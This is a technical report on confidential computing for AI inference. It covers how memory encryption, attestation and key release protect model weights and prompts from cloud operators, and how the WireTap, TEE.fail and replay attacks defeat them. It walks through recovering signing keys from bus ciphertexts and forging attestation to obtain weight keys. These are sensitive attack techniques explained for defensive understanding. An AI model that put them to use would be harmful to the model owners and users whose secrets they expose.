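# Confidential computing for AI workloads and the trust still placed in cloud providers

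## Confidential computing and the parties a customer still trusts

Confidential computing lets a customer run software on another organisation's computer without letting that organisation read or alter it. Processor makers build the isolation into their chips. This isolation protects data while a program is using it, which ordinary encryption of disks and network connections does not. In AI, it protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the prompts that users send to the model. Both are often on a cloud provider's servers. The main products are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which isolate whole virtual machines on server processors, and a matching mode on NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

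A customer who uses these products no longer has to trust the provider's system software or the administrators who run it to keep data secret. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and anyone who can get at the running machine with tools.

### What the operator of an ordinary server can read

A company that rents an AI server usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that may share physical hardware with other customers' machines. The provider's hypervisor is the software that creates these virtual machines, schedules them and allocates their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on an ordinary server the hypervisor can read and write everything inside them. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine (the "guest") with a special instruction, and the guest runs until something interrupts it, such as a disk request.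 The processor then saves the guest's registers, small stores for the values in use at that moment, and returns control to the hypervisor. This cycle repeats millions of times a second, and each time the hypervisor can read the saved registers. It also controls the tables that map the guest's memory addresses to physical memory, so it can find any page of the guest's data, or pause the guest and copy all of its memory.

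Encrypting the disk protects the model's weights in storage, and encrypting the network connection protects the prompt in transit, but the server has to decrypt both before the model can use them. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, consists largely of multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, and that arithmetic needs the real values. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rules it out for now as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

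An administrator who copies the memory of an ordinary inference server gets whatever prompts and weights are in it at the time. Providers restrict their staff with background checks, access audits and separated networks. Asad and colleagues call such controls "administrative rather than cryptographic". They make abuse less likely but don't reduce the hypervisor's access.

### Who wants what hidden from whom

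Three parties are involved with such a server. The model owner is the company whose weights run there, the user sends prompts and receives answers, and the infrastructure operator, usually a cloud provider, owns or runs the servers and the building. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner wants to keep the weights and the model's architecture secret from the operator and the user, and the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the operator and the model owner. They say the operator wants to host the service and be able to assure the other two that it cannot read their secrets.

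One company can fill two of these roles. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models confidentially, distinguishes AI providers that control their own servers from those that rent virtual machines in a public cloud. A provider running its own data centre controls the hardware and software and can read every prompt, so only the user needs protection from the operator. If the provider rents virtual machines, the cloud host can also examine their memory, so the model owner needs protection too.

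A service can satisfy the model owner and still leave the user exposed. It might hide the weights from the cloud provider perfectly while the model owner's software logs every prompt. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as independent goals. They add that the user should be able to verify which software handles the prompt and audit where the data goes inside it. Without that, the prompt may well stay confidential, but the user has to trust the model owner to keep it so. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists "payload logging by the application itself" among the things that confidential computing does not prevent.

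### The isolated machine

Confidential computing runs a workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor and its memory. Intel's older SGX isolates part of a single program, so programmers had to split their applications in two to use it. It also did not support GPUs. SEV-SNP and TDX isolate an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which runs existing software without changes to the source code.

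Security engineers measure the gain by how much the trusted computing base (TCB) shrinks. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. For an ordinary virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor and the rest of the operator's system software. For a CVM, it includes, in theory, only the processor, the chip vendor's firmware and the software inside the CVM.

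AMD introduced SEV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines, in 2016, and added encryption of saved registers with SEV-ES in 2017. Both assumed what AMD (2020) called a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might contain bugs but was not malicious. For SEV-SNP, the white paper instead treats the hypervisor, the host's boot firmware, device drivers, attached devices and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together.

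Memory encryption is the main way confidential computing keeps data secret. When a CVM starts on an AMD server, the security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random encryption key for that CVM alone. It loads the key over a path the hypervisor cannot reach into the memory controller, the circuit that carries all data to and from the memory chips. The controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor chip and decrypts it as it returns, so a hypervisor that reads the CVM's memory reads ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the CVM's registers before it hands control to the hypervisor. Intel's design similarly gives each CVM, which Intel calls a "trust domain", its own key, and places an Intel-signed software module between the hypervisor and the CVM.

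With encryption alone, a hypervisor can still damage data it cannot read or replace an encrypted page with an older version. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory that virtual machines may use, and the processor refuses writes by anyone else. According to AMD, the intended result is that a CVM reading one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

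A CVM sets aside some memory pages as shared so that it can exchange data with systems outside it. The hypervisor can read these pages, so anything the CVM puts there needs its own encryption, such as TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

### Measurement, attestation and the release of a key

The operator launches the CVM from an unencrypted software image, so it could read any decryption key stored in the image or alter the image to leak whatever the CVM later receives. The secrets therefore have to arrive after the CVM has started, and somebody has to verify that it is the right CVM before they are sent.

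When a confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement, and changing a single bit of the software produces a different one. The CVM can then request an attestation, which is a report containing the measurement, the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier for the chip. The report is signed with an attestation key that the chip vendor has certified, so a remote party can check it against the vendor's public certificates without asking the operator anything.

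The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how to make the delivery of secrets depend on this check. The steps below apply this method to an encrypted weight file on an AMD server.

1. The model owner encrypts the weight file and uploads it to the operator's storage. The key stays with a key-release service elsewhere, together with a list of approved measurements.
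2. The hypervisor copies the software image into memory and starts the CVM. The security processor measures the image and creates the CVM's memory key.
3. Software inside the CVM generates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. The key-release service receives the report. It checks the signature and the vendor's certificates, then the firmware version and security settings, then the measurement.
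5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
6. The CVM recovers the weight key, reads the weight file from the operator's disk and decrypts it in private memory. A separate protected channel carries the weights to the GPU.

Intel's white paper on TDX gives the public key as an example of what a CVM might put in its report. Step 3 matters because every message here passes through the operator's network. If the report contained only the measurement, the operator could forward a genuine report with its own public key and receive the weight key in a form it could decrypt. Because the signature also covers the CVM's public key, a copied report is useless to the operator, which lacks the matching private key. If the operator alters the image, the measurement will be wrong, and if it starts the correct image in an ordinary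 virtual machine, it gets no valid report.

To send a prompt, the user's software asks the service for an attestation report, checks it as the key-release service did, and takes from it a key for an encrypted session with the CVM. It encrypts the prompt with that key and sends it. The operator's network equipment and hypervisor carry the ciphertext to a shared page. The CVM copies it from there into private memory and decrypts it. The model computes an answer, which the CVM encrypts before sending it back through the shared page. The operator never handles readable text, but it can still tell that a message arrived, when it arrived, and roughly how long it was.

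Attestation has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without breaking the hardware. It identifies software but does not establish that the software is safe. An image with a back door still produces a valid measurement, so somebody must examine the code before its measurement is approved. The measurement can also be incomplete, because a CVM can add memory pages after it starts and the initial report does not cover them. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software verifies the next before starting it. However, cloud providers often supply the first pieces, including the firmware that boots the CVM, and do not always let customers inspect them. In October 2025 ANSSI judged a check of the whole chain "impossible to perform on current cloud offerings for confidential VMs", although customers with dedicated physical servers could build one.

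Customers must also trust whoever runs the key-release service. Many use the cloud provider's own key management, which lets the provider they wanted to exclude decide when to release the key. ANSSI points out that bringing one's own key to the provider's service does not change this, because customers must still trust the provider to use the key as promised. NVIDIA treats the key-release authority as a separate party and lists a compromised administrator there among the threats that confidential computing does not cover.

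### Four kinds of attacker

ANSSI sorts the people who might want the weights or prompts into four classes, according to what they can reach.

Other tenants are customers with virtual machines on the same physical server. Ordinary virtual machines should already keep tenants apart, and ANSSI regards a confidential virtual machine (CVM) as a useful second layer of protection in case that separation has a flaw.

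A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee of the operator, controls the host's software and can modify workloads before they start and read or write their memory while they run. Confidential computing is designed for this case, and according to ANSSI no other hardware-based protection against it is on sale. The agency says the customer must still attest the whole TCB and harden the software in the CVM against a hostile host, since operating systems normally assume that the hardware beneath them is trustworthy.

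A physical attacker has access to the server itself, and can read and write the memory chips directly and tap or alter signals between components. The most skilled can also try to extract keys from the processor. ANSSI gives the example of "a malicious CSP" (cloud service provider).

The manufacturer and its supply chain form the last class. Someone there might copy the private keys built into the chips, on which every attestation depends. ANSSI also includes in this class any attacker powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Confidential computing offers no defence against this class, because all its other protections assume that the chip can be trusted. Asad and colleagues write that a customer of SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

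### What the vendors promise and exclude

The vendors' own documents draw roughly the same line but differ in detail. AMD still refers to its 2020 white paper for SEV-SNP's threat model, a statement of the attacks a product should withstand. For TDX, the table uses Intel's September 2020 white paper and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about an attack that reads encrypted memory through an interposer, a circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. For NVIDIA, the table uses *Trust & Threat Model* and Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025).

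| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and other host software | Covered; all of it is "fully untrusted" | Covered; isolates the CVM from the hypervisor and "any other non-TD software on the platform" | Covered; "software attacks" are in scope |
| Memory chips analysed offline ("cold boot") | "Can be blocked" | Helps defend against it | No separate entry |
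| Attacks on the memory bus of a running machine | "Out of scope" | In 2020, some defence against capturing and altering memory, none against replay; in 2025, interposer attacks of the TEE.fail type "out of scope" | "Basic physical attacks" in scope, "sophisticated physical attacks" out |
| Side channels (leaks through timing, cache use or access patterns) | Architectural ones "not specifically prevented by any hardware means"; optional protection against some others | Some countermeasures, such as a barrier that limits influence on branch prediction between CVMs | Performance counters off in full confidential mode; "side channels" on the list of what is not covered |
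| The vendor's own chip and firmware | "Fully trusted" | Trusted | Trusted, starting from a key fused into the GPU |
| Operator stops the service | "Not part of any of the SEV technology threat models" | "Not a security objective" | "Denial of service attacks" out of scope |

The row on the memory bus is the hardest to interpret. Nertney and Mandakolathur state a goal that interposers on the memory bus and on the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server, "cannot leak data or code". They do not say what separates a basic physical attack from a sophisticated one. NVIDIA encrypts traffic to and from its GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur rely on the processor vendor to protect data in the server's main memory, and AMD and Intel both exclude attacks of this kind. *Trust & Threat Model* lists "physical attack" without qualification among the things not covered, and a cautious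 customer would assume that no physical attack is covered.

Intel's position on physical attacks is less clear-cut than "out of scope". In a 2020 paper, it promised help against "limited forms" of physical attack, including the capture, modification and aliasing of memory contents (aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same memory). In October 2025, after researchers had used interposers against SGX, Intel (2025) said the form of memory encryption involved gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It recommended an additional integrity mode on newer processors to protect against aliasing. It also advised customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", which leaves physical security to whoever guards the building. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments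 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded to the same line of research by saying it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) granted that the new attacks need physical access, but replied, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." This is wrong about AMD's documented threat model, which has excluded attacks on a live memory bus since 2020. The objection has more force as a complaint about what customers think they are buying. ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equal to running the workload on one's own premises, and that would have to include resistance to physical attack.

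How well SEV-SNP protects a customer from "the operator" depends on whether that means an employee or the company. The design treats the business running the hypervisor as untrusted but the business hosting the hardware as trusted, and Asad and colleagues note that these are typically the same business. The distinction makes sense, and the protection is real, when the attacker is an employee with administrator rights but no access to the server hall, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely. But a provider that decided as a company to read a customer's data could send a technician to tamper with the server. ANSSI therefore advises customers who fear deliberate attack by their provider to choose another provider or use their own guarded hardware.

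The exclusion is awkward for owners of the most sensitive models. A RAND report on securing model weights defines five levels of security, the top two meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at those two levels and requires the trusted execution environment to include protections against physical attack. By the vendors' own account, a standard confidential virtual machine does not meet that requirement.

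### The operator can always switch the machine off

None of the vendors tries to guarantee that a confidential workload will keep running. The operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the CVM, so NVIDIA describes the platform operator as still trusted for availability. In AMD's design this is partly deliberate. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can end any CVM at any time, without permission from the CVM, so that it can always take back control of the processor. Otherwise a malicious customer could seize a shared server and lock out everyone else.

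Switching the machine off does not by itself reveal anything. The memory keys are temporary, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur the hardware destroys them when a CVM shuts down or a GPU resets. The customer does lose the service, for which the usual remedies are spare capacity, a second provider and contractual penalties. If a company other than the operator runs the key-release service, a failure at either company can stop the model, because a CVM that restarts while that service is down or unreachable cannot get its weight key.

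## Reading encrypted memory from the memory bus

All data that a CVM keeps in main memory travels encrypted over the memory bus between the processor and the memory modules. In 2025 academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they recorded this traffic with an interposer and worked out secret keys from it without breaking the cipher. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment. Both attacks exploit the fact that, with the encryption Intel and AMD use on servers, writing the same value to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext over the bus twice.

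### How servers encrypt memory

Server processors encrypt memory with AES, the standard block cipher, which turns each 16-byte block of data into another 16-byte block under a secret key. AES alone would have an obvious flaw here, because every block of zeros in memory would look identical. The processors therefore mix the block's address into the calculation, in a mode that cryptographers call XEX, or in its close relative XTS. For one block the formula is

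C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and E_K1 is AES encryption under the key K1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 at each bit where two strings differ. The tweak, T, is a 128-bit value that the processor derives from the block's physical address, using a second secret key in XTS. To decrypt, the processor reverses the steps: P = D_K1(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D_K1 is AES decryption.

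The tweak hides whether different addresses hold the same value, but it doesn't hide repeated values at a single address. K1 stays the same while the CVM runs, and T depends only on the address, so encryption is deterministic: the same P at the same address always gives the same C. If a program writes "yes" to an address, then "no", then "yes" again, someone watching the bus sees that the first and third ciphertexts match. They can't tell from this alone what the program wrote, but if they learn the first value some other way, they also know the third.

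Engineers designed XTS for disks, where a thief gets only one ciphertext for each address and has nothing to compare it with. The same is true of someone who removes the memory modules from a stopped server. An attacker with an interposer on a running server can see the ciphertext change and sometimes change back. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first released in March 2021, acknowledges that the scheme protects against hardware attackers only if they see the ciphertext once "and not while the system is changing the data".

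According to Asad and colleagues, AMD moved from 128-bit AES keys on its Milan server chips to 256-bit keys on Genoa and later generations. The longer keys don't prevent attacks that compare ciphertexts, because those attacks don't require the key.

### Why Intel gave up the stronger scheme

Intel's early SGX chips, made for personal computers, did not have this weakness. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a proposal for a new kind of memory protection, gives the formula for such designs:

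C = P ⊕ AES(PA || VN)

The PC version of SGX encrypts each 64-byte block of memory using its physical address (PA) and its own 64-bit version number (VN). The processor joins the two, encrypts the result, and combines the output with the data. Because the version number changes at every write, writing "yes" twice to the same address produces two unrelated ciphertexts. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, credits the changing version number with making PC SGX resistant to attacks like WireTap and TEE.fail.

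At 64 bits for every 64 bytes, the version numbers take up an eighth as much space as the data they protect, which is too much to fit on the chip. Intel stored them in ordinary memory and protected them with a tree of counters, whose top level stays inside the processor, so that nobody could restore an old version number undetected. But a program that reads protected memory may have to wait while the processor also fetches several levels of the tree. Johnson and colleagues considered two ways to protect more memory. Adding storage on the chip increases the protected area only in proportion, while adding a level to the tree multiplies it by eight but requires another fetch.

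Server customers wanted far more memory than the old design could cover, partly because they had begun to put whole applications inside SGX. According to "TEE.fail", a poster by Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues (2026) on the attack they developed, Intel changed its encryption to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of about 2,000. Under the old design, by the rule of eight, that increase would have needed four more levels of the tree, and the version numbers alone would have filled 128 GB. AI workloads need the larger limit because a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, for example, occupies 140 GB.

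For its server chips, from 2021 on, Intel dropped the tree and the version numbers and adopted AES-XTS, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. According to Johnson and colleagues, the server version keeps all the old protections against hostile software. Against hostile hardware, it no longer detects altered data or old data put back in place (the loss of freshness), and it keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once. To stop software from collecting ciphertexts, the processor marks each protected line of memory with a spare bit in the error-correction data and returns a fixed value when ordinary software tries to read that line. An interposer bypasses this check because it copies the data from the wires.

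Researchers outside Intel did not always recognize how much protection the change removed. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a different memory protection scheme for servers, correctly identifies replay protection as the guarantee Intel dropped, but still lists memory bus probing among the attacks that server SGX prevents.

### A dictionary of ciphertexts

Recognising a repeated value is useful to an attacker when a program handles only a few possible values and the choice among them depends on a secret. Signing a message with ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme, is a good example. The software picks a fresh 256-bit secret number k and multiplies a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve by k. To do this quickly, many programs cut k into 64 pieces of four bits. Four bits have 16 possible values, so the program first computes a table of 16 entries, from 0 × G to 15 × G. Then, for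 each piece in order, it multiplies its running total by 16, looks up the matching table entry and adds it.

Anyone can compute the table. The secret lies in which entries the program looks up, and in what order. Suppose, to simplify, that the program uses one fixed slot in memory as scratch space. It writes each entry there while building the table, in order from 0 to 15, and later copies each entry it looks up into the same slot. Someone recording the bus during the first stage can write down which ciphertext belongs to which entry:

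| Entry written to the slot | Four bits of k that select it | Ciphertext seen on the bus (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 × G | 0000 | 5e 17 … |
| 1 × G | 0001 | c1 a4 … |
| 2 × G | 0010 | 08 6b … |
| … | … | … |
| 11 × G | 1011 | 9a f2 … |
| … | … | … |
| 15 × G | 1111 | 73 0d … |

When the lookups begin, the observer sees "9a f2", then "08 6b", then "9a f2" again. Those are entries 11, 2 and 11, so k starts with 1011 0010 1011. After 64 recognised lookups, the observer has all 256 bits without decrypting anything. The attack still works if the observer misses a few lookups. Each missed lookup leaves 16 possibilities, so five leave about a million candidates for k, which a computer can quickly test against the finished signature.

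From k it is one line of algebra to the long-term private key, d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the signer computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is a hash of the message and n is a public constant. An attacker who has the message, the signature and k knows everything in the equation except d, and can solve for it: d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n. A single signature is enough.

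Programmers who write cryptographic software already defend against attackers who share a processor with their code. They write "constant-time" code, which runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is, so neither timing nor cache use reveals it. But the values in memory must still vary with the secret for the program to compute the right answer, and deterministic encryption makes each of those values recognisable.

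The dictionary method needs a short list of candidate values for each block. A 16-byte block of model weights could hold an enormous number of values, so the method is a poor way to read weights off the bus. An attacker would do better to target the keys that protect the weights.

### WireTap

Researchers had tapped the memory bus of an SGX machine before. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the memory addresses requested by the processor, which are sent unencrypted. They used the pattern of addresses to recover confidential data from Hunspell, a spell checker, and Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. Their attack did not use the contents of memory, so the version numbers in Intel's older scheme did not prevent it. Chuang and colleagues cite this work for an estimate that the equipment costs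 around $170,000. Figures of that size reassured companies that build on TEEs. According to Chuang and colleagues, such companies often argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive instruments.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, undercut that argument. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* (2025) reports that they built a passive interposer, which copies signals without changing them, from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They attacked SGX on a server with DDR4, the older of the two types of memory now common in servers. Intel identifies the affected platform as its third-generation Xeon. The researchers slowed the memory traffic to collect it, and forced the protected program's data out of the processor's cache and onto the bus.

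The researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, even though Intel's attestation service rated the machine as fully trusted. They then tried the key on three blockchain services, Phala, Secret and Crust. Phala and Secret run programs on data that they keep encrypted so that even the people who operate the machines can't read it. The researchers used forged attestation reports to obtain the keys for that data and could decrypt it across each network. On Crust, where members store files, they showed that an operator could fake the proof of storage.

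### TEE.fail and the forged Intel reports

WireTap did not affect newer servers with DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record. Intel's TDX and AMD's latest SEV-SNP processors run on these servers. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the method to DDR5, again for under $1,000, and demonstrated it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

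The price covers the equipment but not the considerable skilled work involved. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which on DDR5 means 16 channels, and the researchers' interposer could monitor only one. They had to work out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then change the host's operating system to route the data they wanted through the monitored channel. They also used their control of the host to pause the protected program at chosen moments. An attacker therefore needs both administrator rights and physical access to the server. The cloud provider as a company has both, whereas a rogue administrator working remotely lacks physical access and a technician may lack administrator rights.

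The most damaging result is that an attacker can forge attestation reports for Intel machines. For both SGX and TDX, the signatures on these reports depend on a small Intel-written program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave. It holds a secret key that Intel has certified for that machine, and uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign individual reports. The program runs on the main processor and keeps its data in main memory, so data from its signing calculation crosses the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered the secret key by observing a single signing operation on a machine with the attestation status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted machine. They used it to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report on any processor, without a TEE.

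The procedure for releasing a model's weights, described in the previous section, depends entirely on such reports. An attacker could forge one containing the approved measurement and their own public key. The signature, certificates and measurement would all pass the checks, and the key-release service would encrypt the weight key for the attacker. The attacker would not need physical access to the server that runs the model, because a key extracted from any Intel machine would work unless the service accepts only machines registered in advance.

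Chuang and colleagues tested forged reports on real services. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars each month. It uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the operators. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and place trades ahead of pending transactions without detection. They also defeated the protection of every application that relies on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running ordinary packaged software inside TDX.

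### The borrowed GPU attestation

Users can run AI software with dstack on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The GPU signs its own attestation report, separate from the processor's. Chuang and colleagues found they could present a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. The report was genuine, so they did not need an NVIDIA key or have to attack the GPU's memory.

This worked because the GPU's report establishes only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right mode. The customer relies on software in the CVM to check that this is the GPU actually in use. If the CVM's report is forged, that software need not exist, and the check may never happen. The researchers ran two applications this way, a service that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents for running code) and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with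 no TEE protection. A user of the language model would have verified everything correctly and then sent prompts to a machine whose operator could read them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they could also return incorrect output to such a user.

### Keys taken from the workload itself

Protecting Intel's signing program better would not solve the problem, because the interposer works on the customer's own software too. To show this, Chuang and colleagues returned to Secret, which then had a market value of $57 million. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key inside SGX. The researchers left Intel's certified key alone and observed Secret's own program using a private key for ECDH, a method by which two parties agree on a shared secret. They used that private key to obtain the master key, and with it the confidential data of the whole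 network. ECDH is in one respect easier to attack than a signature, because the program splits the private key itself into pieces, so the lookups reveal it directly.

A CVM that receives model weights is exposed in a similar way. It generates a private key before requesting its attestation report, and later uses that key to recover the weight key. If it does this with the same kind of elliptic-curve code, an operator with an interposer on that server could try to extract the private key and, if successful, decrypt the weight key when it arrives. Restricting key release to known machines would not prevent this, because the machine and its report would both be genuine.

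The result on AMD's processors was narrower. Researchers had already built practical attacks on SEV in which the hypervisor read a CVM's encrypted memory and watched for repeats. AMD responded on Zen 5 with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted data. Asad and colleagues write that hardware has "since closed" this side channel, which is true for the hypervisor, but the encrypted data still crosses the memory bus. With ciphertext hiding switched on, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a CVM running OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library whose ECDSA code is constant-time. Anyone holding such a key could impersonate a web service that signs its connections with it.

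The researchers did not report forging AMD's attestation. AMD's security processor signs the reports, whereas Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, so Sakurai describes this kind of key theft as a danger for SGX and TDX. An AMD customer can therefore be more confident that a report is real, but has no assurance that the operator isn't reading keys from the machine it describes.

### The vendors' replies and the prospects for a fix

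The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA of TEE.fail between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider, a security news site. It said all three acknowledged the findings and were reportedly evaluating mitigations. But on October 28, AMD and Intel both said such attacks remain out of scope, and AMD said it planned no mitigations. Intel had taken the same view of WireTap and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier the industry uses to track a security flaw.

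The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack could go unnoticed. A forged attestation report passes the same checks as a real one, and a passive interposer doesn't alter the data it reads.

The WireTap researchers suggested several defences, which SecurityWeek lists. One is to ensure that each encrypted block contains enough randomness. For example, a program could store eight bytes of data beside eight random bytes that it changes at every write. This would double the memory needed for that data and require rewriting the cryptographic code. The Hacker News says that software countermeasures are likely to be expensive. Another defence is to encrypt the signature inside the attestation report, so that an attacker who has k would still lack s and could not compute the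 private key. This helps protect Intel's keys but not an ECDH key like Secret's. The researchers also proposed faster memory buses, but TEE.fail has since succeeded on DDR5.

No server processor on sale has gone back to encryption that changes with every write. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against aliasing, but it does not make the encryption change with every write. *TME-Box* (2024), a paper on isolating parts of a program with Intel's memory encryption, explains that the processor computes a short authentication code for each 64-byte line when writing it and checks the code when reading the line back. This detects changes to memory, but it does not detect a passive interposer, which alters nothing.

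Changing the encryption itself requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption engine with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. The researchers expect attacks on the bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. Some research designs would have less overhead than Intel's old counter tree. For example, *Secure Scattered Memory* reports a 10% slowdown compared with AES-XTS for a scheme that also prevents replay. Meanwhile, several blockchain services that relied on TEEs have started checking whether a machine is in a data centre they trust.

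## Replaying and redirecting encrypted memory

WireTap and TEE.fail only record what crosses the memory bus, but other attacks change what a confidential virtual machine (CVM) reads back from its own memory. BadRAM, published in December 2024, used equipment that cost about $10. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM (September 2025) and $159 for DDRop (September 2026). These attacks work without breaking the encryption because server processors cannot tell whether the encrypted data at an address is the latest that a program wrote there. With DDRop, researchers read the private memory of a CVM on Intel TDX and showed how a CVM with a back door could pass attestation as approved software.

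### Old data that still decrypts

Memory can be confidential without having integrity or freshness. Confidentiality means that nobody without the key can read the data. Integrity means that the processor detects whether someone has altered it. Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written. Freshness needs its own protection because an old value is still genuine data that the processor wrote.

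Suppose a CVM running a language model stores a setting that controls whether it logs users' prompts. The setting is on during testing, and the software turns it off before the first real user arrives.

| Step | Setting | Ciphertext in memory (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The CVM writes the setting | Logging on | 4d 90 … |
| 2. The CVM writes it again | Logging off | e2 1b … |
| 3. An attacker puts the first ciphertext back | | 4d 90 … |
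| 4. The CVM reads the setting | Logging on | 4d 90 … |

In step 4, the processor decrypts with the formula from the previous section, P = D_K1(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T. The key K1 is the same as in step 1, and the tweak T depends only on the address. The old ciphertext therefore decrypts to the old setting, and the CVM starts logging prompts again. The attacker needs to know which write to undo, but doesn't need to read either value.

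Altering the ciphertext gives an attacker less control. Flipping a single bit makes the whole 16-byte block decrypt to unpredictable bytes. Copying the block to another address has the same effect, because the tweak no longer matches. Without an integrity check, the processor passes these bytes to the program as if they were valid data.

An authentication code solves that problem but not the one in the table. The processor computes the code from the ciphertext, the tweak and a secret key, stores it beside the data and checks it at every read. Because nothing in this calculation changes with time, an attacker who saves an old ciphertext and its code can later put both back, and they will still match.

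### A tree of counters

To detect old data, the processor needs a record of how often each piece of memory has changed, and an attacker must not be able to reset that record to an earlier state. Intel's early SGX chips kept a version number for each line of memory and used it to compute the line's authentication code. But these numbers were stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old version number along with the old line and its old authentication code.

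The tree prevents this by also counting changes to the version numbers. Eight version numbers share a node, and the node's authentication code depends on a counter one level up. Eight of those counters share a node too, and the pattern repeats up to a top level inside the processor. Every write increases one counter at each level. An attacker who restores an old line must also restore the node holding its version number, but that node's code no longer matches the counter above it. Restoring that counter only moves the mismatch up a level, until it reaches the counter inside the processor, which the attacker can't change.

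The number of levels depends on how many lines the tree covers. 512 MB contains 2²³ lines of 64 bytes. Each level reduces the number of nodes by a factor of eight, or 2³, so reaching a single node takes 23/3 levels, rounded up to 8. One terabyte has 2³⁴ lines and needs 12 levels. In the worst case, a program that reads one line from a terabyte of protected memory waits while the processor fetches and checks 11 nodes besides the data. The twelfth is already on the chip. Each write must update all 12 levels.

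Real designs do better than the worst case because the processor keeps recently used nodes in its cache and can hold more than one node at the top. Johnson and colleagues considered caching for Intel's servers and judged that it would recover only some of the lost speed. They were also concerned that the tree would take memory away from customers. By the same arithmetic, the version numbers on a one-terabyte machine would fill 128 GB, and the levels above them would fill about 18 GB more.

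The makers of server processors have all left out the tree. A table in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) shows which protections remained, including those in CCA, the equivalent technology for Arm-based processors.

| Technology | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX (PCs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
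| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The table covers only what the memory encryption guarantees. AMD promises integrity for SEV-SNP, but relies on access checks inside the processor rather than the encryption to provide it. The "yes" for TDX overstates its protection, since TDX computes authentication codes only in an optional mode.

### BadRAM and the false memory size

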